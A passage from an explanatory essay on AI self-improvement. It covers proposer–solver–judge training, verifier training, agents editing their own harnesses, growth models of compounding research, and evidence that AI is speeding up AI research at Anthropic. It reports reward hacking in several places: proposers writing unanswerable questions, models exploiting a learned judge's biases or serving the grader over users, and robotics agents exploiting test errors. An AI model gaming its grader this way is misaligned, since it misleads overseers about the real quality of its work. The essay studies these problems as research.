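Without step 3, the proposer could earn the full reward by writing questions that have no answer. The check removes most of these, because a solver would usually fail on them even with the documents. It can still let through a question with several correct answers. A language model also decides whether the solver's answer matches the expected one, so the method still relies partly on a learned judge.

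Lu and colleagues report improvements across a range of search benchmarks, both for models new to this kind of training and for agents that already had some. People supplied the list of answers and wrote the web pages, but nobody had to write questions or grade the solver's answers. As long as people keep publishing new pages, the training also has the lasting supply of outside data that Zenil's theorem requires.

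### Training a better verifier

Many tasks have no answer that a search could find, so a judge has to assess the work. A judge that never improves limits the solver, because once it rates all the solver's answers as equally good, its scores no longer guide training.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, trained a better verifier (a learned judge, despite its name) by using the fact that mistakes are easier to find with the correct solution at hand. They gave one copy of a model a problem, a faulty attempt and the correct solution, and asked it for feedback. They then trained a second copy, which saw only the problem and the attempt, to give feedback more like the first copy's, and also rewarded it for correctly judging whether the attempt was right.

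They tested it on mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter solver got right less than 20 per cent of the time. After 20 rounds of feedback and revision, the solver got about twice as many right with the trained verifier as with an untrained one. The untrained verifier gave steadily higher marks even though accuracy did not improve. On the hardest science questions, the solver's success rate rose from 1.5 per cent without feedback to 21.0 per cent with feedback from the trained verifier.

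Wu and Raghunathan then added this feedback to the training of a solver that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve. The solver received feedback between attempts and earned a reward if its final answer matched the known one.

| Training of the solver | Correct at first attempt | Correct after 20 rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning only | 23.7% | 30.4% |
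| Further training with its own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Further training with the trained verifier's feedback | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The solver got past its plateau even on first attempts, where it had no feedback. Most of that gain, 6.1 of 7.5 points, also appeared when the solver gave itself feedback, so revising mattered more than the trained verifier. The verifier helped more over many rounds of revision than on first attempts. Both versions used known answers to set the reward, which is probably why self-criticism helped here and not in DeVilling's experiment. The verifier stayed fixed while the solver trained, so these results don't show whether the two could keep improving each other.

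### Training the judge alongside the solver

Chu and colleagues tried to keep all the roles improving without known answers. Their system, J-Zero, trains a proposer, a solver and a judge in turn. To avoid training the judge on its own judgments, they give it pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. In some pairs, the solver's answer should beat the proposer's, because only the solver has been trained to answer questions. In others, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller questions should beat one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

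With a judge that was updated during training, a 4-billion-parameter model improved over ten rounds from 44.9 to 54.4 on tests with checkable answers, and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. With a frozen judge, it levelled off after about three rounds and reached 52.7 on the checkable tests and 16.4 on the open-ended tasks. R-Zero and G-Zero, another system without outside training data, peaked in the second round. Updating the judge therefore prolonged the improvement, especially on open-ended tasks, but the model made most of the gain even with a frozen judge.

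The pairs were less reliable than the design assumes. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, compare the answers in each pair. Claude preferred the assembled answer only 21 per cent of the time in the first round, and the figure did not pass half until the fourth. So for three rounds, at least by Claude's standards, most of these pairs trained the judge to prefer the worse answer. The solver's answers beat the proposer's 88 per cent of the time at first, and about 66 per cent later.

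J-Zero also began with outside help, since its judge was an existing reward model that other researchers had trained on curated preferences. The solver trained for only 150 steps over ten rounds, so a longer run could still plateau.

#### G-Zero's hints

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, do without a judge. Their proposer writes a question together with a hint. The solver answers without the hint, and the program then measures how much less likely that answer becomes once the solver sees it:

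δ = average over the words of [log *P*(word without the hint) − log *P*(word with the hint)]

If the hint lowers a word's probability from 1/2 to 1/8, for example, that word contributes log 4, or about 1.4. A large δ earns the proposer a high reward, minus penalties for long hints and repeated questions. The solver then trains to prefer its answer with the hint over its answer without it. Huang and colleagues train it only on pairs with below-average shifts, partly because very large shifts can make training unstable.

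Two rounds raised average scores slightly, from 34.0 to 35.4 for one 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.8 to 43.9 for another. The signal's weakness is that a misleading hint can also make the first answer less likely, so δ measures how much the answer changed but not whether it improved. The guarantee that Huang and colleagues prove depends on the hinted answer usually being better.

#### Testing a judge before promoting it

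The Red Queen Gödel Machine protects against a judge that drifts. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is useful, and the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. The underlying language model stays the same while agents edit the code around it, which controls things like its instructions and tools, and the system keeps the versions that do well.

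*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) divides the search into periods. One judge grades all the work within a period, while the search also produces rival judges. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the current judge only if it does better on a fixed set of cases with known verdicts, such as human grades for proofs or accepted and rejected code changes. The program then deletes every score that depended on the old judge, so it never compares scores from different judges.

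On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the agent this search found passed 82.1 per cent of new tasks. The agent from a similar search with fixed evaluation passed 75.0 per cent, and the unmodified model passed 68.8 per cent. Both searches could run the benchmark's tests, which already gave a reliable signal, so the evolving judge, a code reviewer, only had to add to it.

The evidence is weaker where no such tests exist. Four AI reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of the scientific papers by the new method's best writer, compared with 21.8 per cent for a writer from the older search. No person reviewed the papers, and one of the reviewers came from the new method. The reviewers' acceptance rates for the same writer ranged from 5 to 86 per cent. On olympiad proofs, the new method's best agent scored 4.33 out of 7, against 4.07 for a system designed by people. Without the new method's own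 grader on the panel, the agent scored 4.03 and the system designed by people scored 4.08.

Iacob and colleagues also found that a reviewer from the older search accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. They collected AI-written papers accepted by reviewers that had since been replaced, and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. This produced a reviewer that accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates, though equal rates are right only if the two groups of papers are equally good.

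### When an internal score stops being useful

In *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026), agents detected that their score had become misleading. They were running the post-training of Nemotron, an open language model with 30 billion parameters. Post-training is the stage that turns a general text predictor into a more useful model. Over four rounds and several weeks, with no human help, teams of eight agents changed the training data and settings, ran the training and tested the results. After each round, a coordinating agent rewrote the plan for the next.

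The agents had an internal development score and a score on the public leaderboard of a reasoning competition run by the chip company NVIDIA. At first they tried to raise the development score by working on the model's weakest subjects. In later rounds, some versions reached record development scores of 0.93 to 0.94, and their score on equations rose from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but their leaderboard scores stayed between 0.84 and 0.85.

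The coordinating agent concluded that the development score no longer predicted success. It asked the next team for changes that might lower that score but raise the leaderboard score, such as giving less weight to subjects with too many training examples. The final model scored 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and ranked eighth of about 4,000.

The agents needed some skill to diagnose the problem and change the plan, but people had told them to give the leaderboard score priority. This was in the coordinating agent's fixed instructions, along with guidance to treat a gap between the two scores as useful information. With only the development score, the agents would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Each round also started from the same training code, which people had checked, so only the plan and a record of findings carried over.

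### Serving the judge instead of the goal

A learner that gets stronger may become better at the task, or better at predicting what its grader will reward. These usually look the same because the grader rewards what the users want. To tell them apart, a researcher could teach a model that its grader rewards one thing and its users want another, then see which one it does.

More varied training might encourage a model to aim for whatever its grader rewards, because that strategy can work on many different tasks. Suppose a developer runs a million training attempts. If they all use one task, a trick specific to that task has a million chances to earn a reward. If they are spread evenly over a thousand tasks, each such trick has only a thousand chances, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards can still help in all million attempts.

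Careful reasoning benefits from variety in the same way, so this is not a reason to avoid varied training, but it does complicate using diverse tasks to keep self-play going. A model that optimizes only for its grade still has to produce a valid proof when a proof checker does the grading. With a learned judge, the model may find it easier to exploit the judge's biases than to do the task well, and a stronger model may be better at finding those biases.

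### Choosing what to work on

Research taste, the ability to choose questions worth answering, has no verifier. The value of a question may become clear only years later, and researchers often disagree about it even then.

Chen and colleagues point out that judging a proposed direction is different from thinking of one. Researchers can partly test the judging. Chen and colleagues describe a 2026 test, SoundnessBench, that pairs 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions with human reviewers' ratings of their soundness. The twelve leading models tested were consistently too optimistic about the proposals. Researchers can also test how well an agent chooses experiments for a fixed goal by measuring how much computing power it needs to reach that goal.

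Neither test shows whether a goal is, or remains, worth pursuing. A system with a reliable verifier and varied tasks can keep raising its own scores on a question that no longer matters. Chen and colleagues suggest testing for this by giving a system a deliberately outdated goal and measuring how much evidence it needs to abandon it. No such benchmark existed when they wrote in July 2026.

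## Are AI systems' improvements to AI compounding?

At some laboratories, AI systems now write most of the code and run many of the experiments, although people still choose most of the questions. This helps AI developers, but the improvement compounds only if each advance makes the next one come sooner. A simple growth model shows what that would require.

### The condition for compounding

Let *S* be software efficiency, meaning how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power. Let *R* be all the research done so far. The model assumes that

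*S* = *R*^*r*

The exponent *r*, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. If *r* is 0.8, doubling cumulative research multiplies efficiency by 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips do twice as much research each month. But ideas also get harder to find. To double *S* again, *R* must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. The work grows by 2^(1/*r*) and the pace of work by 2, so each doubling takes

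2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the later ones take:

| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 4.2 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 17.0 months | 57 months |

Doublings speed up only if *r* is above 1. At 1.2 they shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 110 months in the model. No real software can be infinitely efficient, so *r* would have to fall at some point. At 0.8 the doublings slow down but never stop, and efficiency grows roughly as the fourth power of time. Every value of *r* between 0 and 1 gives a result between the two outcomes Yudkowsky expected from a self-improving loop, which were flatlining and blowing up.

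Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The second doubling would take 34 months at the bottom of that range and about 7 months at the top. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives a value of about 0.8 for the chess engine Stockfish.

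These estimates are weak. Laboratories publish little about how many people work on research, and headcounts don't distinguish beginners from experts. A chess engine is also much narrower than a language model. The most serious problem is that laboratories added chips and researchers at the same time. Attributing gains from the chips to the researchers overstates what extra AI researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

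### Can thinking replace experiments?

Researchers have to test their ideas, and testing takes computing power. A more realistic model therefore has two inputs, labour (*L*) and compute for experiments (*C*). Economists often combine inputs like this:

*Y* = [½*C*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *Y* is research output and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes √(*C* × *L*). If both inputs start at 1 and AI then multiplies labour while compute stays fixed, output depends heavily on σ.

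| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ using data from four leading laboratories between 2014 and 2024. In one of their models, the estimate implied that labour and compute are strong substitutes. In the other, σ was close to zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves almost nothing without more compute.

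The models give different results because they measure compute differently. The first measures all research compute. Chips became much cheaper relative to salaries during this period, and laboratories bought far more computing power per researcher, as one would expect if compute and researchers can replace each other. The second measures how many experiments a laboratory could run near the scale of its largest models. If a laboratory's research compute grows a hundredfold, but so does the compute needed to train its largest model, the first measure rises a hundredfold and the second stays the same. The number of such large experiments per researcher hardly responded to changes in their relative cost, which suggests that researchers can't substitute for experiments.

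Which model is right depends on how well small experiments predict results in large AI models. If they predict them well, a clever researcher can learn a lot from experiments on a few chips. More efficient software would also reduce the compute each experiment needs, unless the models worth testing grow just as fast. Whitfill and Wu caution that their data on research compute and wages are limited, and propose randomised trials to settle the question.

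Even the middle case, σ = 1, makes compounding harder. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that research speed might grow as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute is fixed and *r* measures the return to both inputs together, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 0.55) times as long as the last. At *r* = 1.2, which produced acceleration in the simple model, progress would slow, with the first three doublings taking 12, 14.6 and 17.8 months. Progress would accelerate only if *r* were above 1.8. For technology in general, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives cognitive and physical inputs weights of 0.7 and 0.3, based on the share of American research spending that goes on labour. With those weights, *r* would have to exceed 1.4.

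Some research tasks may also remain beyond AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two separate benefits of better AI: it does more research per unit of compute, and it can take over tasks that only people could do before. The second matters because research tasks depend on one another. In the extreme case where no task can substitute for another and a tenth of them still require people, even infinitely fast AI could raise output only tenfold, once everyone had moved to those tasks. If AI took over half of them, the limit would rise to twentyfold. Using compute more efficiently wouldn't change the limit. The model leaves out experimental compute, so it describes only one of the two bottlenecks.

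### Agents that rewrite their own tools

The most literal examples of self-improvement are agents that edit their own harness, the code around a language model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. An early one, STOP (the Self-Taught Optimizer), improves other programs and then tries to improve its own code. According to *Dalek* (2026), its average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. So the same loop can make a system better or worse, depending on how capable the model is.

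The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round it picks a promising agent, has that agent edit its own code, tests the result on programming tasks, and adds the new agent to the archive. Over 80 rounds, with the underlying language model unchanged, its score on SWE-bench, a test made from real software faults, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. That rise doesn't show whether later rounds found improvements sooner than earlier ones. But the system did better than a version in which the original agent made all the edits, so agents that were better at programming were also better at improving agents, at least for a while.

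In a successor system, the editing procedure can be edited too. *Hyperagents* (2026) reports that this system improved faster at grading mathematical proofs when it started from agents already improved in another domain than when it started from the original agent. It also ended higher, scoring 0.64 after 200 rounds. This comes close to the right test because it compares how far an improved improver and the original get in the same number of rounds. But the confidence interval for the 0.64 score ran from 0.55 to 0.72. When the system started from a strong existing grader instead, 200 rounds raised the score only from 0.67 to 0.70, a difference that could easily be chance on a test of that size.

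Some of these gains may not come from self-improvement, because a system that tries hundreds of edits gets many chances to do well on its test. *Dalek* cites an experiment that compared automatic harness editing with letting the model make more attempts at each task, using the same feedback and computing power for both. Harness editing did not consistently do better, and the edits helped little on new tasks. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same experiment as showing severe overfitting. *Self-Harness* (2026), which limits agents to small, tested edits, presents its own gains as improvement on fixed benchmarks, not as open-ended self-improvement.

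Retraining the model might produce deeper improvements than editing the harness, but agents are not yet good at it. *RSIGym* (2026) let agents do both and compared ten pairs of candidates. The more heavily trained candidate scored lower in eight pairs and solved one more task in each of the other two. Part of the improvement therefore came from using existing abilities better, as it often does after reinforcement learning. The test sets were small, so each comparison indicates only the direction of the difference, not its size. GPT agents began training after a median of 11 minutes, compared with 29 for the others, and ended their searches sooner, so they had less time to diagnose what had gone wrong.

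*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) gives the clearest account of a self-improvement loop that failed to close. It followed agents for 123 rounds as they built a library of robot skills. The robot improved, but the process that improved it depended on human work. People made 113 repairs to the harness during the run, about twice the number of library changes that the agents got accepted. Most of the repairs corrected what the agents were told, remembered or were rewarded for. The agents sometimes found these faults themselves, and an agent that refused a task and explained why was often describing a bug in the harness, but only people could fix it.

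In their survey, Chen and colleagues found a related problem that they call "scientific amnesia". Some agents get better results from one research campaign to the next without accumulating any knowledge of how to do research. Such an agent might keep improving, but there would be no reason to expect its improvement to speed up.

#### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, sped up the training of the models it runs on. In this system, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing power worldwide.

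This is feedback, since Gemini models helped make training Gemini models cheaper, but the effect was small. If every generation saved another 1 per cent, halving the cost of training would take 69 generations. The savings would compound only if better models found larger ones, or found them sooner. Google's researchers described the gains as moderate and said the feedback loop takes months. Like the compiler that speeds up its own code, AlphaEvolve might run out of calculations worth speeding up.

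### How much research does AI do?

Most AI research takes place inside companies, where the best evidence is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures. In May 2026 it said Claude had written over 80 per cent of the code its staff merged into its projects.

More code doesn't mean proportionally more research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated how much faster research might be with AI writing code. In the second quarter of 2026, each Anthropic contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped only with coding, the simplest model gives a speed-up of 8^0.5, or 2.83. This estimate barely changes if coding and other work are better or worse substitutes for each other than the model assumes.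 If they substitute poorly, AI must have made coding extremely fast to produce so much code, which frees a lot of time for other work. If they substitute well, researchers must have moved much of their time into coding, so code output per hour rose less. The two effects nearly cancel when code output has risen about eightfold.

The estimate is more sensitive to the quality of the code. AI may write longer programs to do the same job, and people may use it to write things they would not have bothered to write by hand. If the new code is 1.83 times as long for the same function, Kwa puts the speed-up at around 2 instead. His final estimate is about 2.5.

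Research also speeds up by less than researchers do, because experiments still need chips. With Greenblatt's exponent for labour, making researchers 2.83 times as fast makes research as a whole 1.77 times as fast. This explains how Anthropic could say in April that AI had not come close to doubling its pace of progress, even though its staff were writing several times as much code.

#### The 26 per cent estimate

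Anthropic also estimated how much of its research and development Claude leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this as one of three measures that laboratories should publish. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude studied how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude evaluator rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

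By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work and fully autonomous in none. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) defines "leading" as being able to complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

The rise is too large for modest rating errors to remove. But Claude rated its own work, and a model may overestimate how much of a task it handles well. The figure also doesn't directly measure speed. If people have to wait for experiments or check every result, AI could lead much more of the work without the next model arriving any sooner.

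#### Choosing experiments

If experiments are the bottleneck, AI could help most by choosing better ones. A laboratory that needs half as many experiments to reach the same conclusions has in effect doubled its chips. By Greenblatt's formula, that alone would make research about 1.37 times as fast. If labour and experiments are strong complements, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, research could become up to twice as fast.

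### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the overall pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, chips and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

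The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Unreleased models affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate without the latest internal models was about 1.7. From public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate.

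The estimate also depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the index includes other companies' models. That could mean the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

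METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. They tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. They saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check much of this reasoning. METR discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative. Even people who saw all of that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. The published data are enough to show that progress on these benchmarks probably sped up, but the case that AI caused most of the speedup rests largely on METR's judgment.

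Anthropic's estimates had been moving in the same direction. In August it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of that report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

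### A speed-up or a rising speed-up?

Improvement compounds if a laboratory's speed-up keeps growing because of what it has already built. METR's figure compares one average pace with another, so by itself it can't be used to distinguish compounding from a one-time speed-up. In the simple growth model with *r* = 1.2, doubling times halve after six doublings, which would look like a twofold acceleration. A single change in working practice, such as the spread of coding agents, could look the same even if the pace then stayed at its new level.

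Code output is a rough measure of the change over time. Kwa reports code output for three quarters, and the same formulas convert it into estimates of speed.

| Quarter | Code per contributor, compared with 2021–2024 | Implied speed of a researcher | Implied speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| January–March 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
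| April–June 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

The speed-up was therefore probably rising. The last increase was smaller than the one before, but three quarters are too few to show whether the rise was levelling off. Kwa notes that the last figure may cover only about the first half of its quarter, in which case the trend would put the speed-up at over 10 times by the end of June. The figures combine the gains from better models with the gains from researchers learning to use existing models for more of their work. Only the gains from better models can continue once everyone uses AI for everything it can do.

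Surveys point the same way but are less reliable. METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. The median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025 (in retrospect), 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027 (a forecast). People are poor judges of this. In an earlier METR trial, software developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had slowed them down by about as much. METR (2026) also considered a survey of Anthropic staff weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

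#### Cotra's argument for acceleration

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) makes the most developed case that the speed-up is already growing. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment. She reasons backwards from a doubled pace in four steps.

1. Progress comes from both larger training runs and better methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra estimates 2 to 3 times, allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI.
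2. Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must grow by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Since the number of human researchers is growing at about its old rate, AI has to provide more and more help just to maintain the new pace.
4. After several months at that pace, the help needed today is therefore higher still, perhaps 10 times.

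Anthropic staff informally put it at about 12 times. Cotra compares this to researchers doing ten days of work each day, which a company could not achieve by hiring ten times as many people.

The third step is the important one for compounding because it means that even a pace holding steady at double the old one would be evidence of growing help from AI, provided that staff and compute grow no faster than before. If that help keeps growing faster than ideas get harder to find, progress accelerates further, and Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation would predict superintelligence within a year.

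But the conclusion depends heavily on the assumed formula. If labour and experiments are strong complements, as in one of Whitfill and Wu's models, no amount of extra labour could have doubled the pace. The tenfold figure would then be wrong, and something else, such as better-chosen experiments, would have to explain the speed-up. The tenfold figure is also inferred from the acceleration, so it isn't separate evidence that AI labour caused the acceleration. Kwa's estimate for the second quarter was only 2 to 3 times, although it covered coding alone.

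Some forecasters have changed their minds since METR's assessment. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures on the share of work Claude leads and projected nearly full automation by the end of 2027. That projection rests on a few months of data, and the last tasks AI takes over may be much harder than the first.

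#### Lambert's argument for friction

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, argues in his Interconnects essay on "lossy self-improvement" that AI will become central to AI research without causing a runaway loop. He identifies three kinds of friction.

The first is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, while a leading model has to be good at many things at once. In the final stages of training, most of the difficulty is in gaining the last few per cent without making the model worse at something else. The best researchers rely on intuition about how a large number of ideas will work together.

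The second is that extra agents add less and less. A researcher may get a lot of value from three or four agents, but few people could think of useful work for 300 every day. Copies of one model also tend to suggest similar ideas. The growth equation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accounts for this by raising research effort to a power, λ. If λ is 0.5, ten times as many agents produce only 3.2 times the progress.

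The third friction is organisational. Frontier research uses computing power worth billions of dollars, and Lambert doubts that companies will let AI systems decide how to allocate it. He expects people to keep arguing about which projects get the chips.

Lambert predicted a year or more of rapid progress from these tools, so a faster pace in 2026 does not contradict him. But it is some evidence against his expectation that the long-run trend will look closer to a straight line, because the slope of a straight line would not double. The A-Evolve-Training agents also weaken the first friction a little, since they detected that the score they were improving had stopped being useful, though people had given them a second score to compare it with.

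Results on harder tests of judgment still support Lambert's view. Salvaggio describes a study from summer 2026 that gave agents the research questions behind unpublished conference papers. The agents had to decide how to answer them, and the human researchers then graded the work. The agents built the technical set-up well but failed at the rest. They used feedback poorly and continued with approaches that had clearly failed. Deciding what evidence would settle a question seems harder than raising a known score, though the study came before some of the newest models.

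His second and third frictions are largely untested. The public version includes no evidence on how much each extra agent contributes, though METR's staff may have seen some. This matters because, in the growth model, friction can prevent compounding without stopping progress if it reduces the gain from each improvement enough to bring the effective returns below 1.

### Which limits of self-play apply to research

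Weak verifiers limit AI research much as they limit self-play without a proof checker. The benchmarks behind METR's estimate mostly have clear answers, so they may miss what separates a useful model from one that does well on tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. In the robotics project, capable agents exploited errors in the tests and could not learn anything too subtle for the tests to detect.

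AI systems that improve AI can also have shared blind spots, like KataGo's with rings of stones. When Claude writes the code, runs the experiment and rates how well the work went, the same misconception can affect all three steps. Laboratories can reduce this risk by having people, other companies' models and real users check the work, but these checks are slower than the agents.

AI research has no counterpart to the fixed rules of a game. Go has a perfect way to play that no research can improve on, whereas an AI laboratory can collect new data, buy more chips, and take up new problems when the old ones stop being useful. Efficiency must have some physical limit, but nobody knows how far away it is, and the plateaus in Connect Four and Hex provide no evidence about the distance.

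Research also differs from self-play in that the learner can change. AlphaGo Zero could not change its own learning rule or network design, but AI researchers work on both, and better AI can help them. This removes one reason to expect a plateau, but experiments are still costly. A new learning rule that works in a small model must still be tested in a large one, and the laboratory has to wait for that training run however fast its AI agents are.
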